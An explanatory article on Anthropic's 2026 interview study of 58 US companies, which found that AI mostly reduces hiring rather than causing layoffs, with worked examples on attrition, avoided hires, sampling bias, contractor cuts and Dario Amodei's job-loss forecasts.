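# Anthropic's finding that AI reduces hiring more than it causes layoffs

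## The report's claim and the terms needed to follow it

Anthropic's *Working with AI* examines how businesses are changing their work and staffing as they adopt AI. Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, of Anthropic's economics team, wrote it from 66 interviews at 58 US companies, all Anthropic customers. Anthropic published it on 23 November 2026.

About two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reduction in hiring came from companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed, and the rest came from companies not replacing people who resigned. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that interviewees valued AI mostly for the additional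 work it let them produce and less for cost savings. These are employers' own accounts, and the researchers chose the sample for variety, so the fractions describe the 58 companies and not the US economy.

Anthropic is an AI developer based in San Francisco. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, co-founded it after serving as vice-president of research at OpenAI. Its main product is Claude, a large language model, which is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write prose and computer code, answer questions and work through documents. Companies pay for access to Claude, and some of their employees use it as an assistant in a chat window. Others run it as an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with limited human direction. Anthropic therefore has conflicting commercial interests in how AI affects jobs. Customers may buy Claude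 because it saves labour, but legislators and the public may turn against a company whose product puts people out of work.

McCrory is Anthropic's head of economics. Wilmers is a sociologist by training who has taught at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and Massenkoff is an economist who has taught at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), an earlier Anthropic paper by Massenkoff and McCrory, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, but some suggestive evidence that employers had slowed their hiring of young people in the most exposed occupations. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, came out a month before the interview study and reported that junior posts made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring.

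### How a firm can shrink without laying anyone off

The number of people a firm employs changes in only two ways. People join and people leave, so that

staff this year = staff last year + hires − separations.

The change in a firm's headcount over a year always equals the number of people it hires minus the number who leave, whatever technology it uses. An accounting firm with 200 employees might lose 24 to resignation and six to retirement in a year. It would need to hire 30 people to stay the same size. If it hired only ten, it would end the year with 180 employees, a 10% reduction without any layoffs.

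The same arithmetic applies to a growing firm. Suppose the practice has won new clients and planned to grow from 200 to 230 employees, which would have taken 60 hires: 30 to replace departing staff and 30 to fill new posts. With AI, it needs only 40 hires and ends the year with 210 people. Its payroll would show 5% growth, even though it has 20 fewer jobs than it would have had without AI.

Several words in everyday use run together here, and the evidence makes sense only if they stay apart.

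- Separation: any departure from a firm, whether a resignation, retirement, dismissal or layoff. All 30 people who left the practice count.
- Layoff: the employer ends a job because it no longer needs the work, not because of the worker's conduct. If the practice closes its data-entry desk and lets three clerks go, it has made three layoffs. If it dismisses a clerk for falsifying timesheets, that is a separation but not a layoff.
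- Attrition: a workforce shrinks because the employer does not replace people who resign or retire. The fall from 200 to 180 is attrition.
- Avoided hire: a job that a firm would have filled without AI and did not fill, either a vacancy left open or a post never created. One company in Anthropic's study, by Neely's account, cut the number of reviewers it planned to recruit by more than 90% after it set an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules.
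- Contractor: a person or outside firm that a company pays for work without employing them, often based abroad. A bookkeeping service in Manila that processes the practice's invoices is a contractor.

Attrition and avoided hires overlap but are not the same. When an auditor retires and the practice leaves the post empty because AI now does enough of the work, headcount falls by attrition and there is one avoided hire. If the post stays empty because clients have gone elsewhere, there is attrition but no avoided hire. The 20 posts that the growing practice never created are avoided hires without attrition. The identity excludes contractors, so the practice can end its agreement with the Manila bookkeepers, and several people may lose their livelihoods, without any change in its hires, separations or staff.

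A firm can shrink through attrition only as fast as people choose to leave. At the example's rate of 15% a year, a practice with 200 employees that stopped hiring entirely would have 170 after one year and about 123 after three. An employer that wants to shrink faster has to lay people off.

Separations and layoffs are events, and a personnel department can count them. An avoided hire is a comparison with what would have happened without AI, the counterfactual, which nobody can observe. Written out, the effect of AI on a firm's staff over a year is

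(actual hires − hires without AI) − (actual separations − separations without AI).

For the growing practice, the calculation is (40 − 60) − (30 − 30) = −20, or 20 fewer jobs. The practice's records show the 40 and the first 30. The 60 exists only in a plan or a manager's expectations, so a researcher must either ask the manager, as Anthropic did, or estimate it from similar firms that do not use AI.

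### Why avoided hires are hard to see

Layoffs are easier to observe than avoided hires. Workers who are laid off know when they lost their jobs, and they may receive severance pay or claim unemployment benefits. Local newspapers may also report the layoffs. US federal law generally requires employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and those notices are public. An avoided hire leaves no similar record because the company never advertises the job, and the graduate who would have got it has no way of knowing that the company might have hired them.

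That graduate may not show up in the unemployment figures either. US statisticians count people as unemployed, broadly, if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks. Someone who misses out on a first job in auditing may take one in a shop, stay on for another degree or give up looking for a while, and none of these raises the unemployment rate. Those who keep searching are counted, but the figures don't distinguish them from people who are out of work for other reasons.

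Neely argues that a hiring freeze is politically easier for managers than redundancies because it needs no announcement or consultation, and there is nobody to push back. Neely also quotes the finance chief of the software company ServiceNow, who told investors in October 2026 that efficiency gains mean "we're able to not hire as many people". Neely worries that a company that stops taking on juniors for five years will lack mid-level experts in ten, and that a workforce plan that tracks only departures won't show the shortage coming. This forecast is based on how people learn a trade rather than on measurement, but it does explain why a hiring cut may matter a good deal even where every current employee keeps their job.

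People can also overstate AI's effect on hiring, because there is no record of the jobs that would otherwise have opened. A manager who froze hiring because of weak sales may credit AI because it sounds better, and an outsider can hardly check. Employers can blame AI for layoffs too, but in a layoff it is at least clear that the job existed and that someone lost it.

### Amodei's forecast and its later versions

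Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had already made a much darker prediction than the company's study. In an interview published on 28 May 2025 in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He gave no probability for this. He named technology, finance, law and consulting among the fields at risk, and said that AI's producers had a duty to be honest about what was coming. The interviewers noted critics' usual response that an AI company that talks this way is advertising its product.

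Amodei has restated the forecast several times since, and his tone has varied. On 26 January 2026 he published the essay "The Adolescence of Technology", which Kahn (2026) covered in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. The essay described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans" that would displace work from the lower skill levels upwards and might leave a lasting underclass of people with no job or very low pay, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. This was, if anything, bleaker than his 2025 forecast of high unemployment, which can be temporary.

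By May, Amodei sounded milder. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a press briefing on financial services at which he turned to the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist, observed that as steam engines came to need less coal for the same work, Britain burned more coal in total, because cheaper power found new uses. Applied to labour, the argument is that if AI automates 90% of a job, people spend all their time on the remaining 10% and produce perhaps ten times as much. The service gets cheaper, customers want more of it, and employment need not fall. Amodei then qualified the argument, saying that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and that an economy under that much strain might not adjust smoothly. Lichtenberg suggested that either new evidence had persuaded Amodei to change his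 tone or talk of a bloodbath had become a political liability, but Amodei's remarks at the briefing don't show which.

The milder tone lasted about a month. In a policy essay of June 2026, Amodei saw a "decent possibility" that AI would cause "significant enduring job loss" despite efforts to limit the harm, and suggested that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". *Anthropic's Amodei Advocates for AI-Related Job Displacement Plan* (2026) quotes these phrases. In a passage that Fortune (2026) quoted, he wrote that he was not trying to be a "prophet of doom" but wanted governments and companies to have the best chance to adapt. His remedies included incentives for employers to keep their staff and, if demand for labour fell permanently, a universal basic income. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) led with his proposal that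 AI companies should help to pay for that income. Anthropic was more guarded in *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), released alongside the essay, writing that some displacement "may be an intrinsic consequence of the technology" but admitting that "we cannot say how much".

McCrory, by contrast, wrote in July 2026, four months before the interview study came out, that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market so far and did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. Unemployment was 4.2% in June. He did note that hiring of young workers had weakened in the occupations most exposed to AI. Lichtenberg took this to show that McCrory and Amodei both regard people at the start of their careers as the most vulnerable, though they disagree about whether the trouble will spread.

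The large numbers still circulate. In September, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) presented Anthropic's outline of three levels of disruption to the US job market, with a four-year horizon in the headline. Two days after *Working with AI* appeared, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) repeated Amodei's warning but described a threat to "some" entry-level white-collar jobs rather than half of them.

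### What few layoffs imply for the forecast

Faisal read the interviews as a sign of "something less dramatic, at least for now" than Amodei had predicted. The qualification "at least for now" is needed because a fall in hiring with few layoffs is roughly what one would expect at this stage whether or not Amodei is right, so it is weak evidence against his prediction. If companies absorb AI gradually as a tool, they will recruit a little less and keep the people they have. The change Amodei predicted would start in much the same way. In the sequence that Axios laid out, employers stop opening new jobs, then stop refilling vacant ones, and only after that replace workers with agents.

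The part of the forecast about entry-level jobs could come true without any layoffs. A law firm that hires 20 juniors a year, each of whom spends two years in the post before moving up or out, has 40 juniors at any time. If it cuts its hiring to ten a year, it will have 20 juniors two years later. Half of its entry-level jobs will be gone, even though every junior it hired served the full two years. Whether unemployment then rises depends on what happens to the people the firm turned away, which interviews with the firm would not reveal.

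The two-thirds figure is a share of companies, not a number of jobs. A company that hired one fewer analyst and one that hired 500 fewer each count once towards it. Amodei's figures are for half of a whole class of jobs and for the national unemployment rate. Converting one kind of figure into the other would require knowing how large each cut was and how typical the 58 companies are.

Amodei's forecast allowed one to five years, which means a date between May 2026 and May 2030. The one-year version has already failed, since unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, less than half the lowest figure he gave. The slower versions have more than three years left. In that time, a series of layoffs at companies that had already stopped replacing people who left would support his forecast, and a recovery in junior hiring would be evidence against it.

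## Interviews: how the 58 companies were chosen and questioned

Anthropic's researchers chose the companies for variety. Faisal says they range from start-ups built around AI from the beginning to century-old firms, and include manufacturers, hedge funds, law firms, trucking companies and publishers. Many use other developers' AI tools as well as Claude, so their answers are about AI generally rather than one product. The researchers conducted the 66 anonymous interviews in person over two months.

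Since there were only eight more interviews than companies, at least 50 of the companies gave just one. The study's information about a firm's hiring therefore usually comes from a single conversation and depends a good deal on who was interviewed. Both employees and managers took part, according to ifanr's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site. The people it describes include the chief operating officer of a start-up, the head of engineering at a health-management company, an operations manager and an assistant at a law firm. A chief operating officer normally knows the hiring plan, while an assistant may know how the firm drafts its letters but not how many assistants it plans to recruit next year.

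Anthropic set out three broad questions for the study: how businesses are adopting AI, what bottlenecks and challenges they have faced, and how employers can reorganise human expertise around more capable models. None of these is directly about layoffs, so the count of two companies that had eliminated someone's position is a minimum. It includes only companies whose interviewees described such a case, and a company whose interviewee didn't mention its layoffs would be counted as having none.

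### How the researchers turned conversations into figures

The researchers counted companies for every figure about hiring, layoffs and contractors, including "two-thirds hired less". For other figures they counted uses of AI, a use being one task or process to which a company has applied the technology. They picked about 300 uses out of the interviews and sorted them into categories. The charts that ifanr reproduces group the uses by the kind of value the interviewee described and by how much the company had reorganised its work. The researchers also counted pieces of software that people had built with AI, and grouped each by its purpose and the role of the person who built it. Faisal says they could categorise around 100 of these.

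Coding the interviews takes judgement. At one construction company, a project manager used to ring every site each morning and write a daily progress report for clients. An AI agent now does both, and the manager spends the time talking to clients about larger problems. A coder could reasonably class that as relief from tedious work, as a better service or as a saving in paid hours. The study has categories for all three, so the share in each depends on which one the coder picks in cases like this.

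The average company described about five uses, but enthusiastic companies probably described more than others. Suppose ten companies described 12 uses each and the other 48 described 180 in total. The ten would be 17% of the companies but supply 40% of the uses. They would therefore heavily influence a figure such as "55% of uses raised output", while the hiring figures count each company once.

The figures on value also cover only the uses for which the interviewee said whether there was a gain and where it arose. For example, if 200 of 300 uses met that condition and 110 of those raised output, the reported share would be 55%, but only 37% of all 300 uses would be known to have raised output.

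### What interviews can and cannot establish

Interviewers can ask how a company made a decision, which payroll data does not record. For example, one company used an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules. Its personnel records might show only that it had advertised fewer reviewer jobs. According to ifanr, the managers wanted each reviewer to do twice as much work and hoped to cut the next year's hiring needs by more than 90%. They found that the agent was good enough but that it was hard to persuade reviewers to accept double the workload. Some finished a review in two minutes while others still took more than ten, and the managers considered giving out gift cards to speed up the work.

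This example also shows how easily people can retell a plan as if it had already happened. Neely describes the 90% cut in planned hiring as something the company had done. In ifanr's version, it was a target for the following year, which the company might still miss because of the reviewers' resistance. An interview records a firm's situation at one moment, often when the firm has only partly carried out its decision.

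Fifty-eight companies are enough to uncover most of the common ways firms respond to AI. If 5% of firms respond in a particular way, the chance that a random sample of 58 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁵⁸, or about 95%. Deliberately picking different kinds of firm will often improve the odds by bringing in unusual firms, which is the main reason to choose a varied sample. A researcher who wants to know what happens, and why, learns more from a trucking company and a hedge fund than from two trucking companies.

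Such interviews cannot establish how common a response is across the economy or how many hires AI prevented. Interviewees can only guess how many people they would have hired without AI. Six start-ups estimated that without it they would need, on average, four times their present staff, ifanr reports. For a start-up with ten employees, that implies 30 avoided hires, but if it could have managed with 20 people, AI prevented only ten. If investors would never have paid for 40 salaries, the alternative may have been a smaller business or none at all. The founder of such a company has little to base the estimate on, having never run it without AI.

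### What the figures would mean in a random sample

If the 58 companies had been a random sample of US employers, two out of 58 would give an estimate of 3.4%, but another sample might easily have turned up none, or five. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that about 95% of the ranges from many repeated samples would contain the true share.

The usual textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when the count is as small as two. Here it gives a range from −1.2% to 8.1%, and a share cannot be negative. The statistician Edwin Wilson published a better one in 1927:

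(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share in the sample, n is the number of companies and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For two companies out of 58 it gives about 1% to 12%. Two-thirds of 58 is 39 to the nearest whole company, and for 39 the interval is about 54% to 78%. The ranges do not come close to overlapping. In a random sample, then, bad luck in the draw would not be a plausible explanation for the gap between reduced hiring and layoffs.

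Neither interval applies to the real study, because the formula accounts only for chance error in random sampling and Anthropic did not choose its companies at random. Choosing companies for variety can greatly distort a percentage. In a hypothetical economy, 90% of firms are of an ordinary type, and one in five of these has cut hiring because of AI. The other 10% are technology firms, and nine in ten of these have. The true share is 27%, but a researcher who wants variety and visits equal numbers of each type will find about 55%. Visiting 5,800 firms in the same proportions would make the interval much narrower, but it would still be centered around 55%.

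Interviewing only paying customers adds a second distortion because it leaves out firms that don't use AI, which are less likely to have reduced hiring because of it. If, for illustration, one firm in five used AI seriously and two-thirds of those hired less as a result, the share among all firms would be about 13%. Neely fairly describes a vendor interviewing its own customers as "a signal rather than a census". The researchers make much the same point and, as Faisal reports, offer the study only as a qualitative snapshot.

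### Which way the answers may lean

That caveat covers how the companies were chosen, but not inaccurate answers, which could mislead even in a perfect sample. Most of the likely biases of both kinds would either raise the share of companies that report hiring less or lower the number that report layoffs, so together they would exaggerate the contrast between reduced hiring and layoffs.

Companies that keep paying for Claude presumably find it useful, and the sample leaves out those that tried it and gave up. This raises the share of companies reporting any effect. It should also raise the share reporting layoffs, but probably by less, because some of these customers are young and growing. A start-up that has relied on AI since its first day can easily report avoided hires, but it has few employees whose work AI could take over. The researchers' caveat is sufficient here as long as nobody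 quotes the two-thirds as a national figure.

Managers may not know what their staff are doing. ifanr reports that one executive discovered employees were hiding how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. The law-firm assistant refused to share his methods. Managers' accounts will therefore understate the gains that workers hide. The effect on the layoff count is harder to judge. A manager may remember a departure as a resignation when the employee felt pushed out, which would make layoffs look rarer, and people who have lost their jobs are no longer at the company to give their version. The researchers did talk to employees as well as managers, which helps, but they held only one interview at most companies, so they could seldom compare accounts.

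People may also describe AI as replacing less work than it does. For *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, Anthropic (2025) had Claude interview 1,250 professionals, mostly for 10 to 15 minutes each. Among the 1,000 from the general workforce, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentation, meaning that they worked on a task together with it, and 35% described it as automation, where AI does the task directly. Anthropic's analysis of conversations with Claude showed a more even split, 47% augmentation to 49% automation. If customers in the 2026 interviews also understated how much AI automates, fewer of them would connect it with job losses.

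However, the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 65% is a share of people and the 47% is a share of tasks. The two could differ even if everyone answered accurately. A few heavy users who automate hundreds of small tasks would shift the 47% but barely change the 65%. Anthropic listed several possible explanations for the gap, including inaccurate self-reports, differences between the two samples, and people reworking Claude's output after the conversation ends.

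Customers may be reluctant to admit layoffs to a supplier, which would lower the layoff count. Layoffs are embarrassing, and a customer who explains how many salaries the product has saved gives the supplier an argument for raising its price. Anonymity protects interviewees from readers and competitors, but not from the Anthropic researcher interviewing them. Still, only widespread concealment would overturn the finding that reduced hiring is more common than layoffs. If half of the companies with layoffs had concealed them, the true number would be four of 58. For layoffs to be as common as reduced hiring, 37 companies would have had to conceal them.

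Companies that credit AI for a slowdown with other causes inflate the two-thirds figure, and they are the more serious threat to its accuracy. Because all the interviews took place within two months, the companies faced the same general economic conditions, and the researchers had no earlier period or group of non-users for comparison. They could check the companies' explanations only by asking follow-up questions. An answer that links a specific tool to a specific task and then to a specific post, as the story of the document reviewers does, is more credible than an executive's general talk of "efficiency". If half of the 39 companies had credited AI wrongly, about a third of the sample would still have hired less because of it. The researchers label the value of each use as self-reported, and the causes that companies gave for their hiring decisions should carry the same label.

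Anthropic has an interest in selling a labour-saving product and another in avoiding a public backlash. These can conflict, but a finding of more output, slower hiring and hardly any layoffs suits both fairly well. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that outside researchers had already questioned the motives and framing of the October study by Wilmers and colleagues. Such interests can affect results without anyone being dishonest, through the choice of customers to visit or the treatment of borderline cases. For example, five further companies had removed employees who firmly resisted AI. The study counts them separately from the two that eliminated positions, which is defensible because those employees lost their jobs over their conduct, not because the work had gone. A stricter critic might include them, which would give seven of 58 companies,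 or 12%.

But the researchers also published many comments that a marketing department would have cut. One employee said that helping with an automation project amounted to building their own coffin, and an executive called a mediocre engineer equipped with AI a menace to everyone else. The best protection against bias would be for people with no stake in Anthropic to code the interviews again. Anthropic made that possible for its 2025 study by releasing the transcripts with the participants' consent. Interviews about a company's staffing plans are much harder to release, because the details that make them useful could also identify the company.

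## Interviews: what companies said about hiring, layoffs and contractors

Interviewees described five kinds of change in employment. Together, Neely and *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), Huxiu's reprint of the ifanr article, give the number of companies that reported each.

| What the company did because of AI | Companies | Share of the 58 | Effect on its own payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired less | about 39 | about 67% | fewer hires |
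| Hired more | 10 | 17% | more hires |
| Cut contractors | 9 | 16% | none |
| Dismissed employees who refused to use AI | 5 | 9% | separations, with a smaller staff only if the posts stay empty |
| Eliminated someone's position | 2 | 3% | layoffs |

The counts add up to 65, seven more than the number of companies, so some companies must belong to more than one group. A company can recruit fewer analysts and more AI engineers in the same year, or freeze hiring and also end its contract with a software house abroad. Between nine and 19 companies reported no effect on hiring, depending on how many of the ten that hired more were also among the 39 that hired less.

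### Two ways of hiring less

Neely attributes most of the reductions in hiring to companies growing without adding staff, and about a third to companies not replacing people who resigned. If these are shares of the 39 companies, about 26 avoided creating new posts and about 13 left old ones unfilled, though a company could well have done both.

The head of engineering at a health-management company told the interviewers that the company did not need to recruit as many people because it had bought a lot of extra capacity in the form of tokens, Huxiu reports. Tokens are the fragments of text by which AI developers measure and charge for the use of their models.

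Managers have better grounds for saying that AI is why they didn't replace someone who left than for saying that AI is why they never created a job. When a bookkeeper resigns and the company doesn't look for a successor, the manager knows what work the bookkeeper did and who or what does it now. The manager could still be wrong about why the job wasn't filled.

Jobs that a company never created existed only in its plans, which often assume a fixed ratio of staff to customers. Suppose a software company has 20 support staff for 10,000 customers and expects 15,000 next year. At the same ratio, it would need 30 staff. If 22 turn out to be enough, the manager may say that AI made eight hires unnecessary. But support teams usually get somewhat more efficient as they grow, with or without AI. If 26 people would have been enough without AI, then AI made only four hires unnecessary.

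The evidence is therefore weaker for the larger group of companies. Their accounts may well be true, but most of the reduced hiring in the study is relative to a staffing forecast that no company tested.

### The document reviewers

The company whose AI agent checked documents wanted twice as much work from each reviewer and hoped to cut the next year's hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. Doubling each person's output can cut hiring by much more than half because a company hires only to fill the gap between the staff it has and the staff it needs, and a modest drop in the number it needs can close most of that gap.

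The company's hiring plan is very sensitive to how much faster people actually work with AI. Suppose it has 100 reviewers, loses ten a year and expects twice as many documents. Without AI, it needs 200 reviewers and must hire 110. If AI lets each reviewer handle twice as many documents, it needs only 100 and hires ten, which is 91% fewer hires. If each handles only 50% more, it needs 133 and hires 43, which is 61% fewer.

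Whether AI leads to layoffs also depends on growth. If the number of documents stayed the same and every reviewer worked twice as fast, the company would need 50 reviewers and have 90. It could lay off 40 people or keep them until they resigned. The same agent, working equally well, would reduce hiring at a company with a growing number of documents but create surplus staff at one where the number was flat. This matters for interpreting the low layoff count, because a sample with many growing companies will include few with surplus staff to lay off.

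The reviewers did not speed up as planned. Some took two minutes over a document and others took more than ten. If ten minutes was the normal pace before the department started using the agent, a quarter of the staff working at two minutes all day would be enough to double the department's output. Yet the managers were still considering gift cards as an incentive. Either very few reviewers were that fast, or the fast ones finished sooner and did not take on more documents.

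Reviewers had little reason to take on more work. Those who doubled their pace would get twice the workload for the same pay, with a gift card as small compensation, and would help show that the company could manage without hiring. Some of the slower reviewers may also have been checking the agent's work more carefully. If so, pushing everyone towards two-minute reviews would save on salaries but let more mistakes through.

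### The junior analysts

At another company, executives used to ask analysts who knew SQL, the standard language for retrieving information from databases, for figures such as last quarter's sales by region. The executives then began to type their questions in English to an AI, which writes the query and returns the result. The company decided that it could do without junior analysts.

AI let other people do these analysts' work rather than making the analysts faster, as it was meant to do for the reviewers. A company that makes its analysts twice as productive still needs some of them, but one whose executives write their own queries may not need any junior ones. The executives spend some of their own time on the queries, though, and that time costs more per hour than an analyst's.

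Neely objects that juniors learn what to question in a result by writing queries and having to defend them. The company also loses a check on its executives, because an analyst who works with the data every day is more likely to notice when a query runs without an error but answers the wrong question, for example by counting cancelled orders as sales. According to Huxiu, the chief investment officer of one company in the study discovered that financial forecasts produced with AI relied on outdated assumptions. Someone building the forecasts by hand would have had to choose those assumptions and could have explained them.

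By contrast, a law firm in the study kept its junior lawyers when AI became able to write first drafts of some legal documents. The firm had them review and correct the drafts alongside senior lawyers, so that they would still learn to recognize a good one. The two cases suggest that the loss of junior posts depends partly on whether a company is willing to pay to train juniors who no longer do routine work in return.

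### The start-ups

The largest estimates came from the six start-ups that said they would need, on average, four times as many staff without AI. One extreme guess can skew an average of six. If five founders had said twice as many and the sixth had said 14 times as many, the average would still be four. Founders with striking figures may also have been more likely to volunteer them.

Huxiu reports that the chief operating officer of a start-up built around AI spent 90% of its operating budget on AI tokens and 10% on people. He believed that AI could automate almost all back-office work and saw no need to hire for it.

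The split is between two kinds of spending, and a dollar buys a very different amount of work in each, so it doesn't mean that AI did nine-tenths of the work or replaced nine-tenths of the staff. If the start-up's own product runs on a language model, part of its token bill rises with the number of customers and covers work that no employee would ever have done. A chief operating officer's budget may also leave out the engineers who build the product.

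The case still shows how some founders plan. This start-up began with AI and needed a reason to hire anyone, whereas an older company already has a payroll and looks for places where AI could reduce it. If many new companies do the same as this start-up, AI's effect on employment will come partly from firms that stay small as their revenue grows, and people who look only at job cuts in established firms will miss it.

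### The companies that hired more

Ten companies hired more people because of AI, mainly to roll out the tools, according to Neely. One reason may be that, as Huxiu describes, a company that wants AI to do an expert's work usually needs experts to write the instructions, design the workflow and judge the results. Some companies were also building shared databases and secure places to run software, so people in sales or operations could look up business data and make their own tools.

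These jobs differ from the employment growth Amodei had in mind when he cited the Jevons paradox, which depends on customers buying more of a service as it gets cheaper. If a company hires three engineers to connect AI to its databases, that doesn't show that customers want more of what it sells. Some of the new jobs may disappear once the tools are in place, but others will probably last because software needs upkeep.

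An equipment manufacturer in the study came closer to the Jevons case but did not hire. AI could easily translate its product's interface into ten languages, which might have brought in customers from new countries. Those customers would have needed support in their own languages, and the company had no staff who could provide it. Easy translation alone did not make the whole expansion worthwhile, so the company dropped the feature.

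The ten companies show that the same technology can both add and remove jobs, sometimes in the same building. The study cannot show the net effect because it counts companies rather than jobs.

### Eliminated positions and dismissals over AI

Two companies laid people off after automation eliminated their positions. This is the clearest case of job loss in the study, but the number of companies doesn't show how many people lost their jobs.

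Five other companies dismissed workers for refusing to use AI. Such a dismissal is not a layoff if the work still has to be done. For example, a delivery company that dismisses a driver for refusing to use new route-planning software still needs someone to drive the van.

A good test of whether a dismissal is effectively a layoff is whether the company fills the post again. If it hires another driver who accepts the software, the number of jobs stays the same. If it leaves the post empty because the remaining drivers can now cover the route, AI has removed a job, whatever the stated reason for the dismissal. The count of five dismissals does not separate these outcomes, so some of them could effectively be layoffs.

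The distinction is hardest to apply when a company asks an employee to help automate their own job. Suppose the employee refused, and the company dismissed them and finished the project without them. The company would record a dismissal for conduct and no layoff, even though the job would be gone. It would also have a financial reason to do so, since people dismissed for misconduct seldom get severance pay and can lose unemployment benefits.

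The distinction is defensible as long as readers see both numbers, because a dispute over how to do the work is different from the work disappearing. Counting all five companies as layoffs caused by AI would have little effect on the main comparison, since the total would be seven, less than a fifth of the 39 that hired less. The five are evidence that some employers now treat the use of AI as a condition of employment.

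### Contractors

Nine companies cut contractors who did software development, customer service, legal work and similar tasks, many of them abroad. Huxiu gives two examples. A financial firm cut more than 100 offshore workers who had handled its data and software development. Another company dropped an overseas design firm, and an executive told the interviewers this was because AI now did the work faster, better and more cheaply.

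Executives can compare the cost of contractors and AI more reliably than they can estimate how many hires they avoided. An outside firm sends an invoice, so the company knows what it paid for a set of designs and can compare that with the cost of producing the next set with AI. The company may overrate the quality of the AI designs, and it may have had other complaints about the supplier, but it ended an existing contract and someone now does the work another way.

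Faisal writes that contractors, particularly offshore ones, are "feeling the squeeze first". It would make sense for a company to start with them, since it can usually let a contract lapse without severance pay or conflict with its own staff. But the counts alone do not establish the order, because more than four times as many companies reported hiring less as reported cutting contractors, and each interview covered a company at a single point in time. It would be more useful to know what share of the companies that used contractors had cut them. The nine companies that reported cuts would be three-quarters of the total if only 12 of the 58 used contractors for work that AI can do, but fewer than one in five if 50 did.

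Whether these cuts count as layoffs depends on what happens to the workers afterwards, which another company usually decides. When an American client cancels a contract with an outsourcing firm in Bangalore, the firm may move its developers to another client, keep them on without work for a while or lay them off. Any layoffs would happen at a company that Anthropic did not interview, in a country outside the study. A freelance designer who loses the same kind of contract earns less but is not laid off, because freelancers have no employer.

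The 100 or more offshore workers at the financial firm were already doing the work and then had to stop, so they are much closer to laid-off employees than to graduates who never saw a job advertisement. Counting them as avoided hires would be wrong, but so would counting them as 100 layoffs, because some may have been working for another bank within a week.

AI led to layoffs at two companies, or 3% of the sample. Including companies that cut contractors raises the number where AI took away someone's existing work to between nine and 11 (16–19%), depending on whether the two companies with layoffs also cut contractors. Reduced hiring was still far more common, at about 39 companies.

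Counting people instead of companies might give a different result. The financial firm's decision alone affected more than 100 workers. If the two companies with layoffs each cut only a handful of positions, that decision ended more people's work than all the layoffs recorded in the study. But nobody knows how many people the 39 companies would otherwise have hired.

"Few layoffs" therefore holds for the companies' own employees in the United States. Faisal writes of "domestic layoffs", and Huxiu likewise refers to large direct layoffs within the US. Anthropic wrote in its one-line description of the study that the companies "described few layoffs but reduced hiring", without stating that limit or mentioning contractors. The nine companies are good evidence against the idea that AI rarely takes away work people already have, which a reader could easily infer from Anthropic's description.

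Faisal reports that the researchers flagged the contractor cuts as a possible early warning for the international business services industry, which runs call centres, writes software and processes paperwork for clients in other countries. Nine American customers are too few to establish a trend in such a large industry, and the industry's own employment figures, including those for call centres worldwide, are a better test. But if the warning is right, a study of American employers would measure the job losses poorly, because most of the jobs were never on those employers' payrolls.

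Contractors may also help explain why so few employees lost their jobs. Suppose two banks each have 300 software developers, and AI reduces their development work by a third. One bank has 200 employees and 100 contractors, so it ends the contracts and keeps every employee. The other has 300 employees and must lay people off or wait for them to resign. If AI later takes over more of the development work, the first bank will also have only employees left to cut.

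## Interviews: how AI was used and where the gains went

Companies in the study used AI more often to increase output than to reduce spending. The researchers sorted these uses into three kinds of benefit. ifanr reports each kind's share, and Faisal breaks down the output gains.

| Benefit | Share of uses | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| More output for the company | 55% | about half sped up or extended existing work; about half improved products and services or created new ones |
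| Lower costs | 19% | the same work for less money |
| Direct benefit to employees | 7% | less tedious work (6%), more rest (1%) |
| No gain, or none confirmed | 19% | |

These percentages are shares of the uses for which the interviewee said whether and where there was a gain. There were at most about 300 such uses, so the 1% for more rest is about three uses at most. Each use counts equally, whether the tool tidies meeting notes or does the work of a whole department, so the percentages do not measure money or working time.

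Interviewees judged the gains themselves, and such judgments can be wrong. METR, an AI research nonprofit, found that experienced developers working on code they knew well overestimated how much AI helped them. Anthropic (2025) cites that result as a caution in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, a study of its own engineers and researchers.

### How more output can mean fewer hires

An output gain can reduce hiring as much as a cost saving does. Suppose a publisher has ten copy editors who each edit ten books a year, and AI lets each edit 13. Whether the publisher describes the tool as raising output or cutting costs depends on how many books it can sell. If it can sell 130, it keeps all ten editors and would say the tool raised output, but it would have needed 13 editors without AI, so it has avoided three hires. If it can sell only 100, it needs just eight editors and would say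 the same tool cut costs.

The publisher never paid the three salaries, so its spending does not fall when it decides not to recruit. The 19% figure for lower costs therefore probably leaves out much of the money that companies save by not hiring.

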